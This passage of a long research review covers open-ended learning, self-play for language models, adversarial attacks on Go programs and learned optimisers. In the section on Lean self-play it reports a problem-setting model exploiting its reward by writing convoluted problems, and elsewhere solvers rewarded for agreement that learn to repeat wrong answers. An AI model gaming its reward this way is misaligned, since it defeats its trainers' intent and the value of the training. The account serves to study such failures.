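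The main experiment used Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 tasks that they considered interesting with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. One method chose practice tasks at random, and another favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate had recently changed. OMNI also favoured those tasks, but divided a task's chance of being practised by 1,000 if the language model labelled it boring.

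| How the system chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 4 | 3 of 15 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 of 15 |
| By learning progress and the model's judgement | 82 | 14 of 15 |

These are medians over ten runs, and a task counts as learned once the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time. The method that avoided boring tasks also learned more of the boring tasks, presumably because the skills carried over. But Zhang and colleagues decided what was boring, and in this experiment the boring tasks were versions of the interesting ones with a larger number attached. They also gave the model examples of how to choose, and found that replacing the model with their own labels made almost no difference. The result therefore shows that a language model can reproduce a fairly obvious human judgement, and that using this judgement helps an agent learn.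 It is much weaker evidence that the model could identify an important task that people had never thought of.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. One language model proposes a task in words, and another writes code for the simulated world, the reward and a test of success. A further check compares the proposal with similar tasks in the archive and rejects it if it seems uninteresting. A robot then trains on the task, starting from the network that learned the most similar earlier task. If the robot fails, the system can modify the task, for instance by removing some obstacles.

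Faldor and colleagues did not train any robots in their longest demonstration, which ran for 200 rounds, because training would have taken too long. Instead, they assumed that every task could be solved. They also ran five shorter experiments with training, and in one of these the robots learned 16 tasks and failed six. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with the automatic test of success 72.7% of the time, so a person may have judged some of the successes to be failures.

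Faldor and colleagues measured progress with a stricter version of ANNECS, which counts a task only if a language model also judges it interesting compared with those already solved. This count kept rising throughout the short runs and was higher for the full system than for versions without the archive or the interest filter. The comparison is partly circular, because a language model's judgement of interest both filters the system's tasks and helps determine its score. The full system also reached more regions of a map of task descriptions than the other versions did, and that measure didn't depend on the language model's judgement of interest.

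### Novel and learnable, but to whom?

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness as judged by an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as game strategies or aircraft designs, and the observer studies them and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

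Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The two conditions are then:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

In other words, an observer who stops learning at any point will always meet something harder to predict later, but studying more of the sequence always helps them predict what comes next. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because nothing more surprising will come once the observer has learned the statistics of the static. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels may stay surprising, but it fails the learnability condition because past channels don't help predict the next one.

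The observer chooses the error function ℓ, which determines what counts as a surprise. Hughes and colleagues write that interestingness enters their definition through this choice. Someone who watches a walking robot's gait may see endless variety where someone who records only its final position sees none. The observer must choose the error function without knowing anything about the system, to prevent cheating. The observer's memory also matters, because a person reading ever more advanced encyclopedia articles will eventually forget the early ones, and then reading more no longer makes the next article easier to follow.

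Whether a system meets the definition also depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues count AdA, an agent that learned from a huge range of simulated tasks, as open-ended for about a month of training, after which novelty began to level off. They expect POET to stop being open-ended once its walkers can handle every possible terrain.

None of this requires the artifacts to get better. Someone could satisfy both conditions by inventing ever more intricate knots, even if none held more firmly than the last. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) instead makes improvement part of the definition, counting an environment as open-ended only if an agent can keep acquiring useful information that sustains better performance. Neither unlimited rewards nor an infinite choice of actions is enough. This definition excludes the knots unless someone has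 specified what they are for, so it again depends on a measure of performance.

Researchers don't always use the term "open-ended" so strictly. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, describe an open-ended system that writes optimisation programs. Its search is broad but has an explicit target, since it chooses which programs to develop further by their performance scores and how many descendants they already have.

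The people observing a system can also influence what it produces. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) reports interviews with people who ran agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Owners of the agents with the most novel output tended to value novelty for its own sake. One owner of a less novel agent cared mainly that it earned points and didn't look like spam. The interviews can't establish what caused the difference, but they suggest that an agent's apparent creativity may partly reflect its owner's preferences.

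### Reproduction without a target

Natural evolution is the usual example of improvement without a goal. Pugh and colleagues point out that no obvious objective unites all organisms, and that an organism different enough from its predecessors may find a niche with little competition. Evolution produced flight and human intelligence this way, without scoring organisms for either.

In natural evolution, as in Tierra, the unwritten criterion is reproductive success. Variants that leave more surviving offspring become more common. A cattle breeder can choose milk yield as a target in advance and rank any two cows by it. Reproductive success isn't that kind of target. It depends on where an animal lives and what lives around it, so a cow and a cod can't be ranked on a single scale. It also favours no particular result. Fish that colonise dark caves often lose their eyes over many generations,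 and their descendants do well there. Natural selection provides no standard for judging whether the blind fish are an improvement.

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski began the best-known long experiment on this process, with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* descended from a single ancestor. Each day, researchers move a hundredth of every culture into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. Bacteria that multiply faster under this routine take over without anyone selecting them. The researchers freeze samples so they can revive the ancestor and let it compete with its descendants. They define fitness as the ratio of the two growth rates in that contest. The contest doesn't affect which bacteria survive in the main experiment, so it is an audit, with the frozen ancestor as its anchor.

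After 50,000 generations, average fitness was about 1.7, so the evolved bacteria grew roughly 70% faster than the ancestor. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the record. One was a hyperbola, which approaches a ceiling. The other was a power law, in which fitness w after t generations is

w = (1 + bt)ᵃ

This curve rises more and more slowly but has no ceiling. It fitted the data better, and when the researchers fitted it to only the early generations, it predicted the later ones better. The exponent a was about 0.1, so once t is large, doubling the number of generations raises fitness by only about 7%. Doubling fitness from 1.7 to 3.4 would take around a thousand times as many generations.

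The fit shows that the bacteria were still improving and gives no sign of a nearby limit. There could still be a distant one, because the curve would look the same over 50,000 generations. The fit also doesn't suggest that the gains were compounding, since each one took longer than the last. Six populations evolved much higher mutation rates, which changed the process that produced new variants. They gained somewhat more fitness than the others, but their progress also slowed. Fitness here means growth under one daily routine, so the curve doesn't measure whether the bacteria became more complex or would do better in other conditions.

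### Worlds that run out of ideas

Artificial-life researchers have tried to reproduce evolutionary innovation in software, but their simulated worlds have tended to stop producing it, as Tierra did when only neutral variations remained. The end of innovation can be hard to detect because random mutation keeps producing new programs even when none of them are significant.

In 1998, Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard proposed statistics to separate the two cases. Each type of organism has an activity counter that goes up for as long as the type persists. The researchers then run a "shadow" version of the world, with the same births, deaths and mutations but with random choices of which organisms reproduce and die. If a type's counter climbs higher than expected from the shadow run, the type probably survived because it was useful. If a world keeps producing such types, and their total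 activity keeps growing, its evolution counts as unbounded. The fossil record passed this test, but the artificial worlds the researchers had examined didn't. Alastair Channon reported in 2001 that a simulated world called Geb passed. But the test measures whether new types keep arising and persisting, so passing it doesn't show that they became more capable.

Newer measures of novelty often rely on neural networks. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares each image from a simulation with all the earlier ones and scores it as one minus its similarity to the closest match. The method it tests raised this score by 0.009 on average, with a margin of 0.004, a small but detectable change. The score also depends on which differences the network can pick up. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025), a study of automatic art generation, says of its own novelty score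 that the choice of representation encodes the observer's perspective.

An archive can also grow without covering a wider range of ideas. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations with language models, the archive kept growing throughout the runs, but the average distance in meaning between its entries changed little after about 100 evaluations. This is probably because a language model admitted each entry after comparing it with its nearest neighbours. A new entry could differ from those neighbours and still fall between ideas already in the archive.

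Adding variety at the start of the process doesn't reliably solve this. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) examines searches that get stuck on variations of one idea. In a search for molecules, it tested more random sampling, proposals that ignored earlier candidates, searches of outside literature, and two language models working together. These changes sometimes produced large gains, but the benefits varied from run to run. More varied proposals don't help much if the system can't detect that its current idea is unproductive.

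*TerraLingua* (2026) examines whether novelty leads to further development in a simulated society of language-model agents that create artifacts and can build on one another's. In the condition whose artifacts received the highest complexity score, 0.73, agents mostly extended existing artifacts, and highly novel ones were relatively rare. Two other conditions had higher rates of novelty but complexity scores of only 0.63 and 0.60, and many of their artifacts had no descendants. *TerraLingua* therefore proposes judging such systems by how long artifacts persist, how deep their lineages are and whether complexity rises, as well as by novelty.

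## Does self-play remove the need for an external target?

POET and OMNI-EPIC needed filters to decide which new challenges were worth practising. In self-play, a system plays a game against itself and gets suitable challenges without a filter, because its opponent improves whenever it does. The term now also covers language models that set themselves problems to solve. Nobody has to supply opponents, worked examples or a scale of difficulty, so self-play can look like improvement with no external target.

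### A moving opponent and a fixed result

The best-known case is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues described it in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go Through Self-Play* (2018). They gave it the rules and the result of each game, scored as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It did not train on human games or receive any reward for capturing pieces.

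In each position, a neural network estimates how promising each move is, as a set of probabilities p, and the likely result of the game, v. A search then uses these estimates to explore possible continuations and produces better move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large connection strengths.) The first term pulls the network's forecast towards the actual result, and the second pulls its choice of moves towards the search's. The improved network then guides the next search, which gives it better moves to imitate. Each gain therefore helps to produce the next, although the search procedure and the training rule never change.

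Starting from random moves, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. It won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish.

AlphaGo Zero replaced its best player only when a challenger won at least 55% of 400 games against it. Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped that test and kept every update. It could do without the test because every update still depended on who had won, and the definition of winning never changed. AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish could show that it was improving, but its results against itself couldn't, because a player that faces an equal copy of itself scores 50% on average however strong it gets.

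### Winning every round and getting nowhere

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors always chooses rock. A learner that trains only to beat this player will always choose paper. The next learner will choose scissors, and the one after that will choose rock again. Each learner always beats its predecessor, so a record of these wins would look like steady progress, but every learner would score the same against a fixed panel of one rock player, one paper player and one scissors player.

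Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, showed how to separate the two kinds of victory. Let φ(v, w) be player v's average result against player w. Then

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)

where f(v) is v's average result against everyone, and c(v, w) is a cyclic part that averages to zero over v's opponents. If c is small, beating a strong opponent means being a stronger player. In rock-paper-scissors, f is zero for everyone and c accounts for every result, so beating the latest opponent says nothing about general strength.

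An old remedy is to train each new player against all earlier ones. If the past players are one rock and one paper, paper earns an average of 0.5 points per game, scissors earns 0 and rock loses 0.5. The next player therefore chooses paper again, which the simpler process would never do. Once the past players are one rock and three papers, scissors becomes the best reply. Over many rounds, the shares of the three moves approach one third each. No opponent can beat a mixture in those proportions on average, though any individual player is still easy to beat.

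Balduzzi and colleagues extended this idea. They found the mixture of existing players that is hardest to exploit, then trained each player in that mixture against the players it already beats or ties with. This makes each player more specialised and the population more diverse. In games where two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, this method produced stronger populations than plain self-play did.

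How much this matters depends on the game. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each beating the next. From samples of players in Go, StarCraft and other games, they estimated that cycles are most common at middling levels of skill and become rarer towards the top, so a plot of strategies is shaped like a spinning top. If that is right, a population needs to be large and varied enough to get past the middling levels, and plain self-play becomes safer as players approach perfect play.

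AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, used such a population, which *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) calls a league. Its main agents trained against themselves and past members of the league, with extra games against opponents that often beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league, rather than to play well against all opponents. The main agents then had to fix those weaknesses. In a comparison of training methods, plain self-play reached a high rating but did much worse against its most difficult past opponents than a version that mixed in earlier players. The finished agents ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. They had more outside help than AlphaZero, because they started by imitating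 human games and earned extra rewards for following human strategies during training.

### Go programs that amateurs can beat

A program can be far stronger than any human and still lose to an opponent it never met in self-play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that learned mainly by self-play. KataGo did not keep learning while the attackers practised against it. The best attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level.

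The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't recognise the danger until it's too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program without help from a computer. The attacking programs were poor at ordinary Go, so the results form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs and amateurs beat the attacker. The weakness probably persisted because KataGo's own copies rarely played this way, so training seldom penalised it.

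Attempts to fix the weakness have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with new versions of the same ring trick. The definition of winning was explicit, fixed and faithful throughout, and the weakness came from the limited range of opponents in training.

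### Problems that a computer can check

The rules of a board game determine who won, but a problem that a language model invents for itself has no answer key. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) get the answers by running code. A single language model both proposes and solves the problems. To propose one, it writes a short program and an input for it. Ordinary software then runs the program twice and rejects it if it crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives two different outputs. The output of an accepted program is treated as correct. To solve a problem, the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of inputs and outputs.

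The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is:

- 0 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − s otherwise

The proposer thus gets no reward for tasks that are trivial or that the solver never solves, much as POET rejected obstacle courses that were too easy or too hard. The formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A task solved once in ten attempts gives a reward of 0.9, and a task solved five times in ten gives 0.5.

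Self-play raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size trained in a comparable way on problems that people had selected. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps. All three had already learned from huge amounts of human writing and code before self-play began.

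*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) examined these gains by giving the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, and the same models before self-play, k attempts at each test problem. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The self-play models did better when k was small, but the original models caught up as k grew and moved slightly ahead, although this lead was not statistically significant. This suggests that self-play mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find occasionally. Chae and colleagues also found that the models' answers became less varied during training, which leaves fewer new approaches for later training to reward.

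They argue that this kind of self-play can only lead a model to solutions it already gives some probability. In practice, this is less of a limit than it sounds, because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. These tests, on two fairly small models, can't settle the more important question of whether self-play can reach solutions that the original model would almost never produce.

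### Problems that the model marks by majority vote

Most questions can't be checked by running a program. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the solver's own majority supply the answers. R-Zero makes two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them, and trains them in turn. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label, or official answer. If p is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's reward is

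1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for writing similar questions in the same batch. If the result is negative, the reward is zero.

| Attempts out of ten that are correct (Absolute Zero) or match the majority (R-Zero) | Absolute Zero's reward for the problem-setter | R-Zero's reward, before the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero rewards a question most when half of the Solver's answers to it agree. But agreement doesn't measure correctness, so an ambiguous question can get as high a reward as a difficult one. To reduce this problem, R-Zero trains the Solver only on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers agree. The lower limit helps because very low agreement often means that a question is badly posed.

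The Solver learned a good deal at first. Huang and colleagues report these average scores on mathematics tests, with each round of self-play lasting 15 training steps for the Solver:

| Parameters | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
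| 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

The largest model kept improving for longest, but most of every model's gain came in the first round. Less accurate labels may be one reason for the decline. Huang and colleagues compared samples of the labels with answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, which they treated as correct. Label accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions were getting harder, as the Challenger's reward was designed to ensure. The first-round Solver got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's. By the third round, more than a third of the labels rewarded wrong answers. The Solver had improved, but it was also labeling increasingly hard questions itself. Other models that train on their own judgments face the same problem.

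Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that the questions also became repetitive. When they ran R-Zero for five rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth, close to its starting score. By GPT-4o's ratings, the share of new questions that repeated an earlier one in substance rose from 71% to 84%. R-Zero's repetition penalty compared only the wording of questions in the current batch, so it missed repeats from earlier batches and problems that differed only in wording. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can have the same solution as one about cars and their wheels.

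R-Diverse translates each question into a small program for solving it, compares that program with those for all earlier questions, and penalises close matches. In effect, this is novelty search, with the solution method as the behaviour descriptor and past questions as the archive. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 50.68 after three rounds and 52.59 after five. R-Diverse still used majority votes as labels, so inaccurate labels can't be the only reason R-Zero declined. Five rounds are too few to show whether the improvement would last.

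Another way to keep questions varied is to reward the problem-setter for covering neglected topics. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, sorted about 12,500 human-written competition problems into 128 clusters and gave the problem-setter a bonus for questions in neglected clusters. The system did better than five rival self-play methods on six of seven tests. But the clusters came from human-written problems and never changed, so the bonus encouraged the system to cover known areas of mathematics more evenly and gave it no particular reason to go beyond them.

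### Questions drawn from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) brings in outside information from a collection of 20,000 documents. The Challenger reads a passage and writes a question whose answer it takes from the text. The Reasoner, the same model in another role, must answer without seeing the passage. The reference answer therefore no longer depends on the Reasoner's own answers.

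The Challenger's reward is highest when the Reasoner succeeds half the time. Given a passage about the scale of the solar system, an early version of the Challenger generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. A later version generated a question about the distance to a fictional star that is exactly covered by an alien moon during an eclipse.

In one comparison, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 43.9 with the documents and 40.7 without them. In the main comparison, SPICE raised the model's score from 35.8 to 44.9, compared with 39.5 for R-Zero and 40.7 for Absolute Zero. The score was 43.0 when a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions instead. The documents helped, but the model still had to read them correctly to produce a correct answer key.

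Liu and colleagues also tested SPICE on the same documents with the reward formulas from the two earlier systems. It scored 40.7 with Absolute Zero's formula, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 44.9 with its own. But when Chae and colleagues gave Absolute Zero a reward that peaked at a 50% success rate, as R-Zero's and SPICE's do, its accuracy fell by two points. The best reward for the problem-setter seems to depend on the rest of the system.

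### A problem-setter that exploited its reward

Self-play can go wrong even when a computer checks every answer perfectly. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* using Lean, a programming language in which software can check mathematical proofs. They started with 3,323 target problems and a 7-billion-parameter model. For each target the model hadn't solved, a Conjecturer wrote a related but easier problem, and a Solver attempted both. The Conjecturer's basic reward was 1 − s, where s is the Solver's success rate on the new problem. The reward was zero if the new problem went unsolved or was among the easiest 30% in its batch.

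In a run with only this reward, the Conjecturer learned to write needlessly complicated problems. More than 80% of them ended up asking for a proof that at least one of several statements was true, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The problems' conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The Solver could prove many of these problems, which gave it more practice, but the practice helped less with the targets. The Conjecturer had found an easy way to lower the Solver's success rate without writing instructive problems. Every proof was valid, so the fault was in the choice of problems.

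Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, which scores each new problem for its relevance to the target and for its clarity. They multiplied the Conjecturer's basic reward by this score. With the Guide, the new problems kept roughly the length and form of the targets. A curve fitted to the results predicted that the Solver would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. This 1.6-point difference is modest, and the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. The targets themselves seem to have mattered more. When the Conjecturer wrote problems without seeing the targets and without the Guide, the system did no better than ordinary training on the targets alone.

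The Guide was a language model, but its judgments depended partly on the researchers. They read problems from a long trial run, noted their faults and adjusted the Guide's instructions until it gave such problems lower scores. They then froze the Guide for the whole experiment. They expect harder problems to require a Guide that learns, because the features of a useful stepping stone would change as the Solver improved.

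After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the target problems than a related 671-billion-parameter model solved in four attempts at each. But the smaller model had the advantage of training on those problems and attempting each about 1,600 times. Comparing self-play with other methods on the same model is fairer. Self-play solved more problems than sampling many answers from the original model, and its predicted ceiling was 7% higher than that of the best ordinary training method. It also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary training never solved, although it used more computation. This is some evidence that self-play can find solutions that the original model would not find in many attempts.

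### Does the problem-setter become a better teacher?

The problem-setter is part of the improver, as defined earlier, because its choices shape how the solver changes. If training makes the problem-setter a better teacher, the system has become better at improving itself. Several of these experiments compared a problem-setter that learned with one that didn't. In Absolute Zero, training the proposer raised the final average from 45.4 to 46.8. In R-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9 with a trained Challenger and 45.0 with an untrained one. In the Lean experiments, freezing the Conjecturer led to worse results, because the Solver soon learned to solve the kinds of problem the frozen Conjecturer produced.

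These comparisons come close to a swap test, but they show only that a problem-setter helps when it adapts to its student, not that it has become better at teaching in general. Training the problem-setter also takes extra computation. SPICE included a different test, with one role frozen at an early stage. The frozen Reasoner's success rate fell from 55% to 35% against later Challengers, while later Reasoners raised theirs from 55% to 85% against the frozen Challenger. The Challenger had therefore learned to ask harder questions, but the Lean experiments suggest that harder questions can teach less. A full swap test would compare how much new students learned from early and late Challengers.

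### What stays fixed

Each of these systems lets part of its training material change while something else stays put.

| System | What stays fixed | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | the rules and the definition of a win | the player and its opponent |
| Absolute Zero | the code executor | the tasks and the solver |
| R-Zero | the formulas for rewards and labels | the questions, the Solver and the answers it treats as correct |
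| SPICE | the documents | the questions and the Reasoner |
| Self-Guided Self-Play (the Lean system) | the proof checker, the targets and the Guide | the practice problems and the Solver |

R-Zero is the only one of these systems whose correct answers depend on the student. The rule for counting the student's votes is fixed, but the answers it marks as correct can change as the student changes. *When Updating Stops Being Learning (2026)* describes a more general limit: once a self-training system has learned all it can from its own data, further training is like training a model to imitate itself.

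Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested which part has to stay fixed. A system like Absolute Zero uses its executor to decide which tasks enter training and to mark the answers, so the researchers switched these two uses on and off separately. When the executor wasn't marking, the Solver earned a reward for agreeing with its other answers to the same question. Before training, the model correctly predicted the output of about 14% of test programs. When the executor admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose to 71% with the executor marking and to 67% with agreement as the reward. When the system admitted every readable task, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried.

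The collapse happened in two ways. When the Solver was rewarded for agreement, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time. When the executor marked the answers, the training material filled up with programs whose output could vary between runs, so the marks became unreliable. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which each program returns a single, fixed whole number. A Solver rewarded for agreement still got worse, but one marked by the executor stayed close to its starting accuracy even without the filter, because the language ruled out ambiguous tasks.

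When the system used agreement as the reward and admitted just 5% of the tasks that the executor would have rejected, the gap between the Solver's reward and its real accuracy in training jumped from 0.16 to 0.44. The problem didn't show up in test scores until much later. With 40% admitted, accuracy at predicting program outputs had already collapsed, but the average over a broader set of tests was still close to its starting level.

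## Who sets the target when learning rules and algorithms are discovered automatically?

In the self-play systems, the opponents and problems changed, but people had written the rule for updating the network based on results. Researchers have also tried to have systems discover that rule automatically. A system that finds a better way to learn than the one it started with comes closer to recursive self-improvement in the strong sense, but something still has to determine which way of learning is better.

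### Two nested loops

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, uses two loops. The inner loop is ordinary training. A model with adjustable numbers θ attempts a task, a loss function measures its error, and an update rule changes θ to reduce that error. The simplest rule, gradient descent, takes a step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇L(θₜ)

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. Normally a person chooses both α and the form of the rule. In meta-learning, the rule has adjustable numbers of its own, λ, and may be a whole neural network. The outer loop uses the rule to train a model on each of m tasks, then changes λ to reduce

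J(λ) = L₁(θ₁(λ)) + L₂(θ₂(λ)) + … + Lₘ(θₘ(λ))

where θᵢ(λ) is the model that the rule has produced by the end of training on task i.

Somebody has to choose the tasks, the loss and how to combine the results, even though nobody has to specify what a good update looks like. These choices affect which rule is selected. For example, suppose the model is a single number θ that starts at 0 and should reach 1 in one step, and the outer loop can adjust only the learning rate. The loss is (θ − 1)² in task A and 2(θ − 1)² in task B, so the same learning rate moves θ twice as far in B.

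| Outer objective | Best learning rate | Final loss on A | Final loss on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest total loss | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Lowest loss on the worse task | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Lowest loss on A alone | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |

The learning rate that is perfect for A makes no progress on B, where the model jumps from 0 to 2 and ends up as far from its target of 1 as it began. A designer could add a third loop to learn the outer objective, but that loop would need an objective too. However many loops are added, a person still chooses the objective for the top one.

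### VeLO, a learned optimiser

An optimiser is the update rule that trains a neural network. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) replaced the usual hand-written formula with a small neural network, which takes in the slopes and other statistics from a model's training and outputs a change to each of the model's adjustable numbers. The outer loop, which trained this small network, ran for about four weeks on a huge variety of small training tasks and used about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is one of Google's specialised AI chips).

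The outer loop measured the loss at the end of each training run. Most earlier work had used the average loss over the whole run, but Metz and colleagues found that targeting the final loss produced better-trained models. This objective did not reward progress earlier in the run, and VeLO may let the loss stall or even rise partway through, often making a large part of its progress just before the end.

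On 83 small test tasks, VeLO needed no tuning and trained models faster than Adam, a standard hand-designed optimiser, even when Adam used the best of several learning rates. On about half the tasks it was more than four times as fast. But these tasks resembled the tasks used in the outer loop. VeLO's advantage disappeared for models with more than about 500 million parameters and for runs approaching 200,000 steps, both well beyond most of its training. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it did worse than an untuned standard optimiser.

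*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimisers on four larger workloads. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on one of them, but on an image-recognition workload its training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for Adam with default settings. It was no faster overall. It also still needed some tuning, because the user has to specify the number of training steps in advance. One workload reached its training target in time only when this number was set to match the full time allowance, and another only when it was set to match 75% of it.

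The two studies disagree partly because they chose different tasks and competitors. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that any optimiser could look strongest on some other set of tasks. The choice of tasks also matters because the outer loop is worth the compute only if the optimiser works on enough new tasks.

VeLO is itself a neural network, so Metz and colleagues used it to train a new optimiser of the same design. If the new optimiser had been better than VeLO, it could have trained another. At first the loss fell, and the new optimiser matched tuned Adam on more than half of the evaluation tasks. Then training became unstable and the loss rose sharply. VeLO did successfully train an older, simpler learned optimiser, which kept improving over a three-day run. Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimisers were not yet achievable, because training an optimiser was too different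 from the tasks VeLO had been trained on.

### A learning rule discovered from games

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Human-designed rules tell it what to predict, usually its future reward, and how to use the predictions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that was instead learned from toy environments and also worked to some extent on Atari video games. In 2025, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues) reports that a larger version of the idea produced DiscoRL, which it describes as competitive with or better than the best existing methods on several benchmarks.

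DiscoRL's rule is a neural network that starts out random. It takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and determines how the agent should change. Some of those predictions have no meaning assigned in advance. Many agents learn with the same rule, each in its own game. The outer loop estimates how small changes to the rule would affect the agents' performance, then adjusts the rule to increase that performance. After this process, some of the unassigned predictions contained information about upcoming large rewards and about how varied the agent's future choices would be.

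The researchers therefore let the outer loop discover what agents should predict, but not what they should achieve. Performance still meant reward, and the games' designers had decided what earned a reward.

Oh and colleagues discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then tested it on two collections of games outside that training set, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They added those collections to the training set to discover a second version, Disco103. They then used both versions to train new agents in three games that were in neither training set, including the dungeon game NetHack. The rule transferred to games with very different images and actions, and to agents much larger than those used in its discovery. It also improved as the number and variety of training games increased.

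These gains required a great deal of training. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), Disco57 reached its best reported version after about 600 million steps in each game, or about 34 billion in total, and Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores. The researchers trained the rule with a human-designed gradient method and then froze it. They did not use it to discover another rule, so the experiment improved the inner loop but not the outer loop.

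DiscoRL's outer loop also scored agents that learned alone. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) points out that in a cooperative game, each change to one agent alters what its partner learns from, and the partner's changes then affect the first agent.

### Learning from arbitrary rewards

Gaspard, an independent researcher, used DiscoRL's method to test whether humans need to design the training games. GREMLIN generates games from random neural networks, so nobody has any interest in high scores in them. Each game has a state of 32 numbers, four possible actions and 128 steps. Half of the reward penalises any action that differs from that of a randomly generated strategy, and the other half comes from a random function of the next state.

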